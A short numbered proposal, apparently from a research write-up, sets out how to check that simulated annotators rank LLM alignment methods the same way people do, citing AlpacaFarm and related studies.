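1. **Measure human disagreement.** Several people judge each pair of answers, and some judge the same pairs again later. Dubois and colleagues measured disagreement between people, and Kirk and colleagues measured how well people's rankings matched their own ratings. Neither used repeated labels to separate taste from inconsistency.
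2. **Fit the simulator to one group of people.** The researcher adjusts the mix of annotators and the amount of noise until both disagreement rates match, and sets aside other people and prompts for the final test. AlpacaFarm's team tuned its noise but validated it on the same methods and human results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend separate human data for the two purposes but didn't try it.
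3. **Rank the methods under every setting that fits.** Several settings will usually match the human data about equally well. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), four assistants kept their order when three different models played the user, although users accepted 74 to 80% of suggestions with one model and only 23 to 49% with another. That is encouraging, but the test had no human ranking, and the three models could share a bias.
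4. **Have other people judge selected pairs.** The most useful pairs are those that are close or that change order between settings. For a test of alignment methods, the models in these pairs should be trained on human labels. The researcher should also include some randomly chosen pairs that the simulator separates clearly, since a shared bias can make every setting confidently wrong. If ten such pairs all hold, up to about a quarter of the rest could still be wrong. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest a similar human check on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, also untested.
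5. **Report whether the order held.** The report should give the size and uncertainty of each human gap, and treat pairs that people cannot separate as ties. AlpacaFarm comes closest to this step, with a full human ranking, but its team had left out two methods that did badly in simulation.
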